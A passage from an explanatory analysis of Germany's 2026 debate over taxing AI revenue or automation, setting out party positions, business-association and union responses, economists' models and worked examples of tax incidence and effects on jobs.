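This is more specific than anything Wildberger or Prien had proposed, and it avoids one difficulty with a separate AI tax. If a search company earned 100 million euros from advertisements shown beside AI-written answers, officials applying a separate tax would have to decide whether that was advertising revenue or AI revenue. If the same digital tax covered both at the same rate, the company would owe the same amount either way.

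The same problem arises with products at the edge of the list. An accounting program is not on it, but one with an AI assistant might be, and the seller would have an incentive to call the assistant a free extra. In the press release, Vogtschmidt did not give a rate or a threshold, or say how the government should use the money. Her complaint is that foreign companies take value out of Europe, so her tax would make sense even if no German worker ever lost a job to AI.

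The Left was already arguing for taxing digital companies before Wildberger's interview. In a 2026 paper, its parliamentary group cites an estimate by the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft paid only 3.4 percent tax in 2024 on profits they made in Germany. Most companies in the country pay about 30 percent.

If the estimate is right, it explains why the Left wants to tax revenue, which is harder than profit to move to another country on paper. But a revenue tax would close the gap unevenly. To make up the missing 266 million, a company that keeps 30 cents of every euro in sales as profit would have to pay a revenue tax of about 8 percent, while one that keeps 10 cents would have to pay less than 3 percent. The estimate also depends on how much of a multinational's profit is assigned to Germany. The companies and their critics disagree about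 that, so the 3.4 percent is a campaign group's calculation, not an officially assessed tax rate.

In a motion described in a Bundestag committee report, the Greens' parliamentary group asks the government to draft a temporary national digital tax. The tax would end once a European or international solution came into force. The Greens hope a German tax would make it easier for other countries to support such a solution. They also want the government to push for a common European tax on digital companies' revenue.

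The Greens' motion came before the October debate, so it shows that they support a digital tax but not what they think of Wildberger's proposal. The European tax they want would also suit his purpose poorly, because they want the revenue eventually to go to the EU budget as one of the EU's own resources. Germany could then no longer count on that money to retrain its own workers, unless the EU paid some of it back through a common programme.

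The Left, the Greens and much of the SPD want to tax digital companies, so the idea has support in both the government and the opposition. But the three parties lack the Bundestag majority needed to pass a tax together, and the SPD would put the coalition at risk if it voted with the opposition against the Union.

### The AfD and the FDP

The AfD, the largest opposition party in the Bundestag, objected to the idea put forward by Prien, the CDU's education minister. Sven Tritschler, one of the AfD's deputy leaders, claimed in the heading of a press release on 3 November that she wanted an AI tax "instead of AI innovation" (*Sven Tritschler*, 2026). The party described her idea as a new tax on company profits from AI.

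If Prien did mean profits, the charge is weaker than it would be against Wildberger's original proposal, because a young company still losing money on research would owe nothing. A profit tax can still discourage innovation by making start-ups less attractive to investors. An investor in ten start-ups expects most to fail and relies on a large gain from one or two. A special tax on AI profits would reduce that gain, and the investor might prefer to back companies in a country without the tax. How much this matters depends on the rate and on whether the company can deduct its earlier losses.

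The FDP, a pro-business party that lost its seats in the Bundestag in 2025, objected to the SPD's idea on 3 September, as the SPD's closed meeting was beginning. *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026) reports that the party opposed a new tax on companies' AI and accused the SPD of misjudging "the dramatic situation in the country". The label "AI tax" was therefore in use more than five weeks before Wildberger's interview, although the SPD had not specified which instrument its plan would use.

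The FDP objects to adding to companies' costs during a difficult time for the economy. This objection applies to a levy on top of existing contributions. But if the SPD used the money to lower contributions on wages, many employers would pay less than they do now, including the care provider in the table. The FDP could still object that the software firm would pay more, and that Germany needs more companies like it.

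## How did business and technology associations respond?

Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, rejected Wildberger's idea three days after the interview. Other technology associations had already made similar arguments against related charges, including the AI tax they expected from the SPD and a digital tax on large platforms. By contrast, the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to the party, had asked in August whether Germany should keep financing its welfare state so heavily from wages.

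Janik said AI was becoming the central driver of productivity, efficiency and technological progress. A tax on its use would therefore "basically tax progress and productivity", according to the 16 October press release, which Mittelstand Cafe reprinted as *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026).

Wildberger had talked about taxing revenue, and according to the release, he wanted AI companies to share the cost of changing the world of work. Janik's members are mostly retailers, who use AI but don't sell it. A tax would affect them only if AI vendors passed it on or if the law counted a shop's sales as AI revenue.

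Depending on which of these happens, the tax could cost a retailer very little or more than its whole profit. For example, a hypothetical online shop might have annual sales of 20 million euros and a profit of 400,000 euros, and spend 200,000 euros a year on AI tools. If its vendors pass on a 3 percent revenue tax in full, the shop pays 6,000 euros more. But if it uses AI to recommend products to every customer, and the law counts all its sales as AI revenue, it owes 600,000 euros. Wildberger's wording allowed both readings, so a retailers' association had reason to object.

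### Higher prices

Well before the AI debate, Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, responded to a levy on large internet companies planned by Weimer, the minister of state for culture. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said on 30 May 2025 that any surcharge on digital services, whether a tax, levy, fee or tariff, leads directly or indirectly to higher prices for companies, public authorities and consumers in Germany (Bitkom, 2025). He dismissed claims that nobody would notice as unproven and contrary to economic logic.

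Wintergerst is right if vendors can raise their prices without losing many customers. A company that has built its customer service around one vendor's model will probably pay a little more rather than rebuild it, but one that can quickly switch to a cheaper model from a vendor too small to owe the tax may refuse. "Any surcharge" is therefore too sweeping. Even a full increase may be small, as it is for the shop that pays 6,000 euros more, and people who say nobody would notice are roughly right about companies like that one.

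The German start-up association, the Startup-Verband, opposes digital taxes and comparable levies at both national and European level because, it says, large digital companies demonstrably pass them on to start-ups and scale-ups (young companies that are growing fast). It set out this position in its entry in parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), *Standortsicherung durch Ablehnung digitalbezogener Sondersteuermodelle* (2025), which was still current in June 2026.

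Suppose a start-up has annual sales of 2 million euros from a legal research tool and pays a US vendor 800,000 euros a year for the model behind it. If the vendor passes on a 3 percent tax, the start-up pays 24,000 euros more. If the start-up also owes the tax on its own sales, it pays another 60,000 euros. The total of 84,000 euros is 4.2 percent of its sales, more than the 3 percent rate, because the state taxes the model when the vendor sells it and again as part of the finished tool. Exempting small companies would remove the 60,000 euros but not the 24,000.

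Cornelißen's automation levy would exempt small firms. To tax the value these firms shift to software, the state would charge software vendors, model providers and data centres instead. Cornelißen concedes that this does not charge the employer who cuts a job. Vendors could also pass the levy on to customers, so the plan addresses concerns about small firms' tax bills better than concerns about prices.

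### Slower adoption

The internet industry association eco objected to an AI tax almost six weeks before Wildberger's interview. On 4 September, while the SPD's members of parliament were meeting, eco (2026) published a statement by its chair, Oliver Süme. He said Germany had set ambitious targets for using AI, and that the SPD's proposals gave the impression that AI could become more expensive and burdensome for companies. He said the country should promote the change rather than impede it "through new levies or additional regulation".

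Süme was reacting to plans still under discussion, which eco described as higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies. His objection applies to a charge on companies that use AI, but the SPD group's position paper did not commit the group to such a charge.

Süme cited a study that eco had commissioned from the consultancy IW Consult. It found that AI-supported product innovations and new services already generate more than 120 billion euros in turnover. If all of that turnover counted as AI revenue, a 3 percent tax would raise at least 3.6 billion euros, more than twice what the income tax reform was expected to cost for 2027. But companies that put AI into their own products, including German manufacturers, would pay much of the tax, and Süme wants to protect those companies.

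A higher price slows adoption only if price is what holds companies back. When Bitkom (2025) set out in May of that year how Germany could become a centre for AI, it listed the main reasons companies gave for the technology's slow spread: data protection requirements, legal hurdles, a lack of technical knowledge and a shortage of skilled workers. Price was not on the list, and a 3 percent discount would not sway a company that does not know whether it may feed customer data into a model.

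Paperwork could do more damage, because it would add to the legal hurdles. In eco's *Digital Tax Is a Serious Blow to Digitalisation in Germany* (2025), Süme warned that Weimer's tax would require companies to document their business and track users to work out how much advertising revenue arose in Germany. A tax on sales made with AI would give ordinary businesses a similar task. An engineering firm would have to record which designs its staff had made with AI and what share of the price to attribute to it. Some firms might avoid AI to escape this record-keeping. Ordinary businesses would not have this extra work if only large AI vendors had to calculate the tax.

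AI adoption was also rising quickly at the time of the debate. According to company surveys by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, 40.9 percent of companies used AI in 2025 and 54.5 percent in May 2026. The surveys counted a company as a user whether it had automated a department or bought a few subscriptions. A small, simple tax would be unlikely to stop such rapid growth, but it could still affect companies that had not started using AI.

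Cornelißen's levy would also address this objection by letting companies deduct what they spend on retraining staff or moving them into other jobs. A firm that adopts AI and keeps its staff would therefore pay less than one that dismisses them. The deduction would create more paperwork, however, because tax officials would have to decide which training qualifies.

### The burden on European providers

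Associations often argue that a tax aimed at American companies would hit European ones. In April 2025, when politicians discussed a digital tax in response to US tariffs, eco (2025) warned that such a tax would particularly affect the German and European digital economy. Süme repeated in May that such rules could also apply to German companies. Cornelißen's remark about Mistral and Black Forest Labs is based on the same objection.

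The objection holds only if the tax applies to companies of their size. A tax with a high threshold could even help them. If the tax leads a large US vendor to raise its price from 100 to 103 euros, an exempt European rival can keep charging 100 and win customers, or charge 102 and earn more.

The advantage would last only until the European company grew past the threshold. If the threshold were 500 million euros and the rate 3 percent, a provider that reached it would owe 15 million euros a year, perhaps while still making a loss. The government could soften the jump by taxing only sales above the threshold. European companies that rent computing power from US cloud providers could also face higher bills long before they owed any tax.

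The Startup-Verband's lobbying entry calls instead for targeted support for European digital companies and more digital infrastructure. A tax could pay for this, but Wildberger had intended the money for the labour market. The proceeds of Weimer's levy were to go to the media and creative industries, according to Bitkom (2025), which rejected the levy again in November. Bitkom welcomed the aim of strengthening German media but said the levy would weaken Germany as a location for digital business and slow digitalisation.

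### Relocation and competitiveness

The associations warned that Germany would become a worse place to do business. Süme spoke of a competitive disadvantage, and the Startup-Verband warned of *Standortnachteile* (locational disadvantages). Experts Kipper interviewed for ntv also feared for Germany's competitiveness and its medium-sized companies.

Whether a company could escape the tax by moving depends on what the state taxes. If a Berlin company sells AI translation to customers in Germany for 10 million euros a year, a 3 percent tax on those sales costs it 300,000 euros, even if it moves to Lisbon. Its foreign competitors pay the same rate on their German sales, and its own exports are not taxed. A value-added levy would fall on wages and profits in Germany, so a company could escape it by moving its staff and profits abroad. The relocation argument is therefore stronger against the value-added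 levy that the SPD's paper seems to suggest than against the revenue tax Wildberger described.

The tax could also hurt companies that buy AI. If it raises German prices, a car supplier in Stuttgart would pay more for the same software than a competitor in Lyon. The supplier could also have its Polish subsidiary buy the software and do the design work in Poland, in which case Germany might lose both the tax and some engineering jobs. A 3 percent price difference would rarely justify that on its own, but it might add to other reasons for moving, such as wages and energy costs.

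Bitkom also opposed an EU-wide tax, which would apply equally in Stuttgart and Lyon. In late November, Unternehmen-Heute reported that European Council President António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, had proposed an EU-wide digital levy. On 25 November, Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called a planned 3 percent EU tax on certain digital revenue "the wrong way" in a statement titled *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* ("Digital tax burdens Europe's competitiveness", 2026).

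Bitkom has opposed both a national levy for the media and a European tax on digital revenue. The Startup-Verband also opposes national and EU-wide digital taxes in its paper *Warum eine nationale oder EU-weite Digitalsteuer insbesondere Startups und Scaleups schaden würde* (2025), which dates from a tariff dispute, when the purpose of a tax was to retaliate against the United States. These associations seem to object to special taxes on digital business whatever the money is for. They are therefore unlikely to support an AI revenue tax, but their statements on digital taxes are not judgments of Wildberger's proposal.

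### The Wirtschaftsrat's question about wages

Despite its name, the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU (literally the CDU's economic council) is an association with its own members and not a party body. It published its discussion paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit in Deutschland* (2026), two months before Wildberger's interview. The association is mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out whole chains of tasks. It expects them to reduce the hours of human work needed for a given output, even where no occupation disappears completely. It sets out three paths:

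| Path | What AI does to work | What happens to welfare financing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fills gaps left by an ageing workforce | Total wages keep rising, and AI stabilises the system |
| B | Automates routine office and entry-level tasks while new jobs appear elsewhere | Stays broadly sound if people can move into the new jobs |
| C | Replaces much skilled office work, with high returns going to a few global technology companies | Wages fall behind economic output, and contributions come under pressure |

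The Wirtschaftsrat considers path B more likely than path A and calls path C the greatest economic risk. It cites a joint scenario study by three German research organisations in support of B. Faster AI adoption could add about 0.8 percentage points to annual growth over 15 years and leave total employment roughly the same as it would be otherwise. About 1.6 million jobs would appear or disappear during that period.

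Stable employment does not guarantee stable contributions, however. If someone loses an office job that paid 5,000 euros a month and finds another that pays 4,000, the employment figures do not change, but the social insurance funds receive 420 euros less a month. Path B can therefore cause some of the same financial trouble as path C.

The Wirtschaftsrat uses the state pension scheme to show how much depends on wages. The scheme took in about 402 billion euros in 2024, of which 305.9 billion, or 76 percent, came from contributions. On path C, contribution rates might have to rise even while the economy grows. If social spending rose by 20 percent and total wages by only 5 percent, the rate would rise from 42 to 48 percent. That would give employers another reason to automate, which could shrink the contribution base again.

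The Wirtschaftsrat neither demands nor rejects a new tax. It doubts that further burdens on wages make sense. It wants the government to examine whether the present system can last and to look more closely at other sources of finance, and it asks whether "additional sources of value creation and income" should contribute more. A few weeks later, the SPD group demanded that they should, in almost the same words.

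Despite this similarity, the Wirtschaftsrat and the SPD group do not necessarily agree on an AI tax. The Wirtschaftsrat may see new funding sources as a way to reduce the burden on wages, whereas the SPD group left open whether contributions would fall in return. "Other sources" could also mean a higher value-added tax, which customers pay and many Social Democrats would dislike. The association also recommends steps that need no tax, including retraining, regular monitoring of AI's effects, and giving employees shares in their companies or in the profits. Employee shares would spread the gains of a German manufacturer but not those of its American software vendor, unless employees owned shares in the vendor too.

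The Wirtschaftsrat's position on growth is close to Wildberger's. It wants Germany to develop more software, cloud services and industrial AI so that more of the value stays in the country. But it is less worried than he is about using foreign models. It argues that a German machine builder can use one to shorten development times and produce more machines, and that much of the extra value will still arise in Germany. It sees the danger in companies mainly using AI to cut existing jobs while the returns flow abroad.

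The Wirtschaftsrat may have been more open to the idea than eco and Bitkom because its members come from many industries. In the earlier example, a levy that replaced some wage contributions saved the care provider money, but the software firm paid more. An association with both kinds of member has a reason not to rule out such a levy, while many companies in eco and Bitkom resemble the software firm.

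Germany's employers' associations also represent both kinds of company. At the employers' conference in October, Wildberger said there were enough taxes and the employers' president demanded faster reforms, the German news agency dpa reported in *Arbeitgebertag*. Many employers want lower contributions on wages, but if the government lowered them without cutting benefits, it would have to find the money elsewhere.

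## How did trade unions and economists respond?

The German Trade Union Federation (DGB), the umbrella organisation of eight unions, wants the state to collect more from high incomes and large fortunes. Ver.di, the services union, wants to stop companies from dismissing people because of AI. Neither position endorses or rejects Wildberger's tax. The experts who spoke to ntv the day after his interview opposed the tax. In November, a tax campaigner rejected an AI tax in the magazine Surplus, and one of the magazine's editors defended a tax on automation.

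### The unions' tax plans

If employers are to pay lower contributions, someone else has to pay more. The DGB says on its website that it wants to relieve 95 percent of employees and charge the richest 5 percent more. Its tax plan, *Beschäftigte entlasten, Gemeinwesen stärken!* (2026) ("Relieve employees, strengthen the community"), responds to the government's debate about tax relief. The plan rejects spending cuts and criticises proposals to raise consumption taxes such as value-added tax, because they would mainly burden households with small and middle incomes.

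The metalworkers' union IG Metall calls the coalition's income tax reform the lowest common denominator between the governing parties. It has drawn up proposals with the DGB to raise the tax-free allowance by about 3,000 euros to 15,400 euros. The top rate would rise from 42 to 49 percent but apply only from a taxable income of around 89,000 euros. Someone with a taxable income of 189,000 euros would pay 7,000 euros more on income above that threshold, before counting the relief on income below it.

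Michael Vassiliadis, who leads the mining, chemical and energy union IG BCE, would start the top tax rate at about 100,000 euros instead of the current threshold of almost 70,000. According to osna.fm's *Union Seeks Tax Overhaul*, he opposes models that burden the middle class too heavily and has proposed inheritance and wealth taxes. Many chemical workers earn good salaries, which may explain the higher threshold.

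Plans like these would raise money from people who get rich through AI without anyone having to define AI revenue. A founder in Munich would pay the same tax on a given income whether it came from a chatbot or a chain of bakeries. But Germany cannot tax the income or wealth of a US software company's shareholders who live in California. And the social insurance funds would benefit only if the federal government passed the money on, as it already does with some of its tax revenue.

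The unions have a reason to prefer higher taxes to the cuts to the welfare state that Prien wanted alongside an AI tax. In a text on the welfare state, IG Metall argues that people on low incomes have no money left at the end of the month to put aside. They could not easily make up for a pension cut with private savings.

### Ver.di on jobs and dismissals

Three weeks after Wildberger's remark, ver.di leader Frank Werneke told the Funke newspapers that his union was seeing a continuous loss of jobs to AI at banks, insurers, telecoms companies, call centres and IT companies. He did not mention a tax on AI in the comments that the agency dts reported in *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung* (2026).

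Because ver.di has members in these workplaces, Werneke had more evidence than most people in the debate, who were forecasting. But a union sees the jobs that disappear from a call centre more easily than those that appear at a new company without union members. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Werneke himself said that one could only speculate about the future labour market, since many jobs also need filling as the population ages, and he did not know whether this would offset the job losses from AI.

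He wanted to prevent AI from leading to dismissals and called for rules requiring a person to make all important decisions, for example in human resources. He also saw opportunities, because AI could take over repetitive tasks and leave people with more demanding work.

A ban on dismissals would protect people who already have a job, but not those looking for one. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees, 5 percent of them retire or leave each year, and it replaces none of them. After five years it has about 774 employees, without dismissing anyone. If the 226 lost jobs would each have paid 4,000 euros a month, the social insurance funds receive about 4.6 million euros a year less, unless the people the bank would have hired find similar work elsewhere. The graduates whom Wildberger and Prien worried about would lose the most. Werneke's demand would give older employees more time, but it doesn't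 remove the reason for a tax.

Werneke agreed with Wildberger that Europe should build more AI technology. He wanted European cloud services that neither the US nor the Chinese government could access, and said a European AI industry was important for that reason. This argument for independence holds whether or not such an industry pays much tax.

### Could the tax save the welfare state?

On 14 October, Kipper published interviews with experts, with the line "Won't save the welfare state" above the headline. The experts shared the business associations' fears and also warned that an AI tax would not address the cause of the crisis.

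The most familiar cause of the crisis is ageing, which strains the pension scheme even if AI eliminates no jobs. Employees and employers together pay 18.6 percent of wages into the scheme. If 100 contributors finance 50 pensioners today and 60 in ten years, the rate has to rise to about 22.3 percent to keep pensions the same relative to wages, leaving aside the money from the federal budget.

The figures support the experts. Pension contributions totalled 305.9 billion euros in 2024, or about 16.4 billion for each percentage point of the contribution rate. To raise 16.4 billion euros, a 3 percent tax would need almost 550 billion euros in AI sales. Such a tax could not sustain the pension scheme while a large generation retires, even if AI revenue were defined generously.

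This objection applies more to the SPD group and Prien than to Wildberger, because he had wanted to pay for retraining, which costs far less. Training 100,000 people a year at 20,000 euros each would cost 2 billion euros, about an eighth of what one percentage point of the pension contribution raises. A tax too small to rescue the pension scheme could therefore still help pay for courses. The experts' point about the cause is also weaker here, because AI would directly create the need for retraining.

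### Fratzscher's call for state control

When ntv reported Wildberger's proposal on the morning of 13 October, it also reported that Marcel Fratzscher, an economist at the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin), wanted more state control of AI and had warned of a "threat to our existence".

His institute, DIW Berlin, had already published a commentary along these lines, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist zu gefährlich für ein paar Superreiche* ("Artificial intelligence is too dangerous for a few super-rich people"). It accepts that it is often right to give private companies important tasks, but argues that this is no longer an option with a technology as powerful as AI. It mentions the common comparison with nuclear power and says AI may be the greatest threat of our time.

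A tax would do little about this danger, because a company that pays 3 percent of its revenue to the state still decides which models to build and whom to sell them to. Someone who shares Fratzscher's fears might support the tax for other reasons or consider it a distraction from regulation, so his call for control doesn't show whether he supports Wildberger's proposal.

Public ownership could in principle give the state both control over AI companies and revenue from them. If the state owned a tenth of an AI company that paid 500 million euros in dividends, it would receive 50 million and could vote at shareholders' meetings. But a tenth of the votes is rarely enough to decide anything, the state would have to buy the shares first, and many young AI companies pay no dividends.

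### Jirmann against Hauser

Specialists disagreed most clearly in Surplus on 21 November, when Julia Jirmann and the magazine's editor, Max Hauser, debated whether Germany needs an AI tax. Jirmann, who works on tax policy at the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a group that campaigns for tax justice, argued that such a tax misses the problem. She wants an excess-profits tax, a tax on billionaires and effective international rules against profit shifting. Hauser considers an AI tax sensible if it means a tax on automation.

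Jirmann opposes an AI tax even though she believes large technology companies pay too little. The Left cites her organisation's estimate that four US companies pay very little tax on their German profits. The Left wants to tax such companies' revenue instead, while Jirmann would stop them from moving the profits.

An excess-profits tax, one of the three parts of her alternative, applies only to profit above a normal return. If investors have put 1 billion euros into a company and a normal return is 8 percent, the first 80 million euros of profit is exempt. If the company earns 200 million, the tax would apply to the remaining 120 million and, at a rate of 50 percent, would raise 60 million.

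But the tax raises little if the profit is not in Germany. A German subsidiary might earn 30 million euros and pay 28 million of it to another company in the same group as a software licence fee. Only 2 million would be left to tax, which may be why Jirmann also wants rules against profit shifting. Countries would have to agree on those rules, so her plan could take much longer to introduce than a national revenue tax. A German billionaires' tax would be quicker, but most of its revenue would come from fortunes unrelated to AI.

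Jirmann and Hauser may disagree more about the purpose of a tax than about who should pay it. The difference shows in the earlier example of an insurer that saved 8.1 million euros a year by replacing 200 employees with software. If its competitors do the same, the insurer may have to pass the whole saving on to customers through lower premiums. Its profit would then stay normal, so an excess-profits tax would raise nothing, but the social insurance funds would still lose 4.2 million euros a year while the former employees are out of work. A tax on automation could replace some of that money, although the insurer would probably pass the tax on to customers too.

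By contrast, a dominant software company that makes enormous profits and hires more people every year would pay a lot under an excess-profits tax, but might pay rather little under a tax that depends on how few people a company employs. Jirmann's tax is the better choice if the worry is that a few owners will become extremely rich, while Hauser's is better if the worry is that wages can no longer finance social insurance.

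US economists have run into the same difficulty. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed cutting tax benefits for new data centres and introducing a new tax to help the workers and communities most affected by their construction. Other American proposals would tax computing power, the energy that AI models use, or AI companies' windfall profits. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate turned to which tax to choose before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve. In Germany, too, Gates, Wildberger and the SPD group each had a different purpose in mind.

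### Who pays when vendors can raise their prices

The business associations assumed that AI vendors would pass a revenue tax on to their customers. Economists would say that this depends on the competition the vendors face and what it costs them to serve one more customer.

Three hypothetical vendors each charge 100 euros for a licence. The first has close competitors, and its price only just covers its costs. The other two have no serious competitors and set their prices to maximise profit. One of these two spends 40 euros on computing power for each licence, and the other spends almost nothing. In this example, each of them loses the same number of customers with every euro it adds to the price.

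| Vendor | Price before the tax | Price with a 3% revenue tax |
|---|---|---|
| Close competitors, price just covers costs | €100 | €103.09 |
| Dominant, each licence costs €40 to serve | €100 | €100.62 |
| Dominant, each licence costs almost nothing to serve | €100 | €100 |

The competitive vendor has no profit to pay the tax from, so it must charge 103.09 euros to have 100 left. Its rivals face the same tax and raise their prices too. A dominant vendor with no running costs already charges the price that brings in the most revenue. That price is still the best one when the vendor keeps only 97 percent of the revenue, so it leaves the price unchanged and pays the whole tax itself. The dominant vendor with running costs raises its price by 62 cents, sells slightly fewer licences and makes a little less on each.

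The associations are therefore most likely to be right about AI vendors with little profit and many rivals, and least likely to be right about very profitable companies whose customers have few alternatives, which seem to be the ones Wildberger had in mind. AI doesn't fit neatly into either group. Each answer uses computing power, so it costs more to provide than a copy of ordinary software. Several large vendors compete for customers, but switching between them can be costly.

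A separate line on a bill doesn't show who bears the tax either. Since 2020, Google has added a 5 percent surcharge to advertisements shown in Austria, matching the rate of the Austrian digital tax. But Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so advertisers can lower their bids to offset the surcharge. A shop that thinks a click is worth 1.05 euros can bid 1 euro and pay the other 5 cents as the surcharge. The shop then pays what it paid before, and Google bears the tax. If advertisers don't lower their bids, they bear the tax themselves, even though the bill shows the same 5 percent surcharge.

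Jirmann's excess-profits tax, if well designed, would be less likely than a revenue tax to raise this year's prices. A company that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to change it when the state takes half of its profit above a threshold. But the company may invest less, since it keeps less of the reward if a risky project succeeds, and that could mean fewer new products later.

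### Does taxing automation protect jobs?

An employee who earns 50,000 euros a year costs the employer about 60,500 euros, including the employer's share of social contributions. If software can do the same work for 55,000 euros, the company saves about 5,500 euros by switching. Without the contributions, the employee would be cheaper than the software and keep the job. In this case, the contributions cause the automation, and the productivity gain is small or non-existent.

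If the software costs 10,000 euros, the company will replace the employee under any realistic tax. A 10 percent tax on the software would change the decision only if the price before tax is between 55,000 and 60,500 euros. The tax would therefore save only jobs that machines can do slightly more cheaply than people. That is the best argument for Hauser's position, because the country would lose very little productivity by keeping those jobs. The narrow price range also limits how many jobs the tax could save.

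Falling software prices further weaken the tax's effect. If the price halves every year, it drops from 60,500 to 55,000 euros in less than two months, and the company then automates despite the tax. The job lasts longer only if the price falls more slowly or the government keeps raising the rate.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found this kind of excessive automation in the United States. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), they assume that production consists of many tasks and that companies give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper after tax. They calculate that the US taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent after its 2017 tax reform. Compared with the tax system of the 2010s, the best taxes in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent and labour's share of income by a little less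 than one percentage point.

They would prefer to tax labour less and capital more. They consider a tax on automation only for cases where governments can't make that change. Such a tax would also need to apply to tasks that people still do comparatively well, which a tax office would struggle to identify. The results support lower contributions on wages more strongly than a special tax on AI.

The numbers do not transfer directly to Germany, where charges on wages are higher. But a German employee who pays more into the pension scheme receives a higher pension, so part of the contribution is closer to compulsory saving than to a tax. This is less true of health insurance, where someone who pays more generally gets the same treatment. The bias towards software in Germany is probably real, but a contribution rate of 42 percent overstates it.

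João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied how long such a tax should last in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, automation gets steadily cheaper, young people can choose their occupation, and older people in routine jobs can no longer move to other work. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until those older workers retire and then end the tax, because it would make production less efficient without protecting anyone who can't change jobs.

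This result fits Wildberger's idea of money for a transition better than the permanent levy that Cornelißen proposed. It depends on young people being able to find work that machines don't do. If AI keeps moving into new occupations, a 25-year-old who trains as an accountant may be stuck in an automated occupation ten years later, and the reason for the tax would return. In the model, retraining is the better remedy if older workers can change jobs, because there is then less reason to tax the machines that replace them.

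Opponents in the US object to the purpose of such taxes. Bloomberg's April editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that many jobs will disappear and that the problem is real, but argues that it would be wrong to resist the change by taxing AI services and investment. That argument applies to Gates, who wants to slow the replacement of workers, but applies less to a government that would be happy for companies to keep buying AI and taxes it at a low rate to pay for training.

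American specialists often judge the proposals by their neutrality, a common theme across the political spectrum according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A neutral tax system does not push a company towards one way of producing something. Part of Wyden's plan would end a rule that lets data centres deduct the full cost of certain investments immediately. Experts can support this change because it makes the system more neutral, while opposing a new tax on data centres for the opposite reason.

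In Germany, both sides can appeal to the principle that taxes should treat different ways of doing the same work equally. An AI revenue tax would treat a translation program that uses AI worse than one that doesn't. But the present system treats a human translator worse than either program, because only the translator's wage is subject to social security contributions. Lowering contributions for everyone would fix that without requiring a definition of AI, provided the government found the money elsewhere.

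A tax that depends on staffing also creates new ways to avoid it. Cornelißen's levy rises with the ratio of profit to staff costs, so a company could lower its bill by paying its managing director 5 million euros and counting the salary as a staff cost. To prevent this, Cornelißen would count staff costs only up to a limit per person. The limit would keep the levy tied mainly to how many people a company employs, but it would also mean that creating very well-paid jobs reduces the levy by less.

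### What changes if wages fall behind

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to employees. Total wages can rise even when the labour share falls. If the economy grows by 30 percent and the labour share drops from 60 to 50 percent, total wages still rise by about 8 percent, so social insurance would have more money than before. It would get into difficulty only if its spending grew faster than total wages, which is likely if doctors' and nurses' pay keeps up with the rest of the economy.

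The Wirtschaftsrat, which had warned that wages could fall behind economic output, says that to avoid this, productivity gains must lead to additional production, demand and employment, which does not happen automatically.

Mass unemployment would be a bigger problem for the pension scheme than slow wage growth, even if total wages fell short by the same amount. Germany adjusts pensions largely in line with average pay. If AI slows everyone's pay rises, contributions grow more slowly, but so do pensions, and the scheme stays closer to balance at the pensioners' expense. If a tenth of employees lose their jobs and the rest keep their pay, contributions fall by about a tenth while average pay and pensions barely change.

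In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine the extreme case in which machines can do almost all economically valuable work. They conclude that taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue once AI has displaced human labour, because people would still buy things even if few of them earned wages. In a later stage, AI systems would use up a growing share of what the economy produces. Taxes on human consumption would then no longer be enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Germany's debate concerns the first stage, where the argument is for value-added tax rather than an AI tax.

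Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, also favours consumption taxes, but for nearly the opposite reason. He warns against designing tax policy for outlandish scenarios and recommends changes that make sense whatever AI does, including a move towards taxing consumption and reforms to unemployment insurance and to the tax treatment of training. Better tax rules for training would directly serve Wildberger's purpose, though they would help workers retrained by their employers more than people who have already lost their jobs.

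The DGB's objection to higher value-added tax is strongest here, because the increase can take a larger share of income from poorer households. Suppose the standard rate rises from 19 to 21 percent and shops pass it on in full. A household that earns 2,000 euros a month after tax and spends all of it on goods taxed at the standard rate would pay about 34 euros more, or 1.7 percent of its income. A household that earns 10,000 euros and spends 6,000 on such goods would pay about 101 euros more, or 1 percent. The government could return some of the money to poorer households, but then it would have less for pensions and training.

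A consumption tax is harder to avoid than a profit tax because it depends on where customers live, not on where a company reports its profits. Businesses can usually reclaim the value-added tax they pay on AI software, so the tax would not discourage them from using it. But Germany would collect value-added tax on the profits a US vendor earns from German companies only if the vendor's owners spent those profits in Germany.

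## Could a tax on AI revenue be defined, calculated and lawfully levied?

Germany could write a workable definition of AI revenue, but companies could dispute or avoid almost any definition it chose. EU law leaves more room for such a tax than German constitutional law does. In 2020, the EU's highest court accepted similar Hungarian taxes. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows only certain kinds of tax, and a tax on AI revenue does not clearly match any of them.

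### Which sales count as AI revenue?

The narrowest version would tax sales of AI models and of access to them, such as chatbot subscriptions and the fees software firms pay to use a vendor's model. Vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral would pay, and tax officials could take most of the figures from invoices.

Officials cannot always separate AI revenue from other revenue when a vendor sells AI together with something else. Suppose an office program costs 22 euros a month without an AI assistant and 30 euros with one. Officials could count the 8-euro difference as AI revenue. But if the vendor withdraws the cheaper version, officials have no price to compare, and the vendor could claim that the assistant accounts for only 1 euro of the 30.

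This version would also miss companies that run their own models. An insurer that trains a model, or downloads a free one, does not buy access from anyone, so there is no sale to tax.

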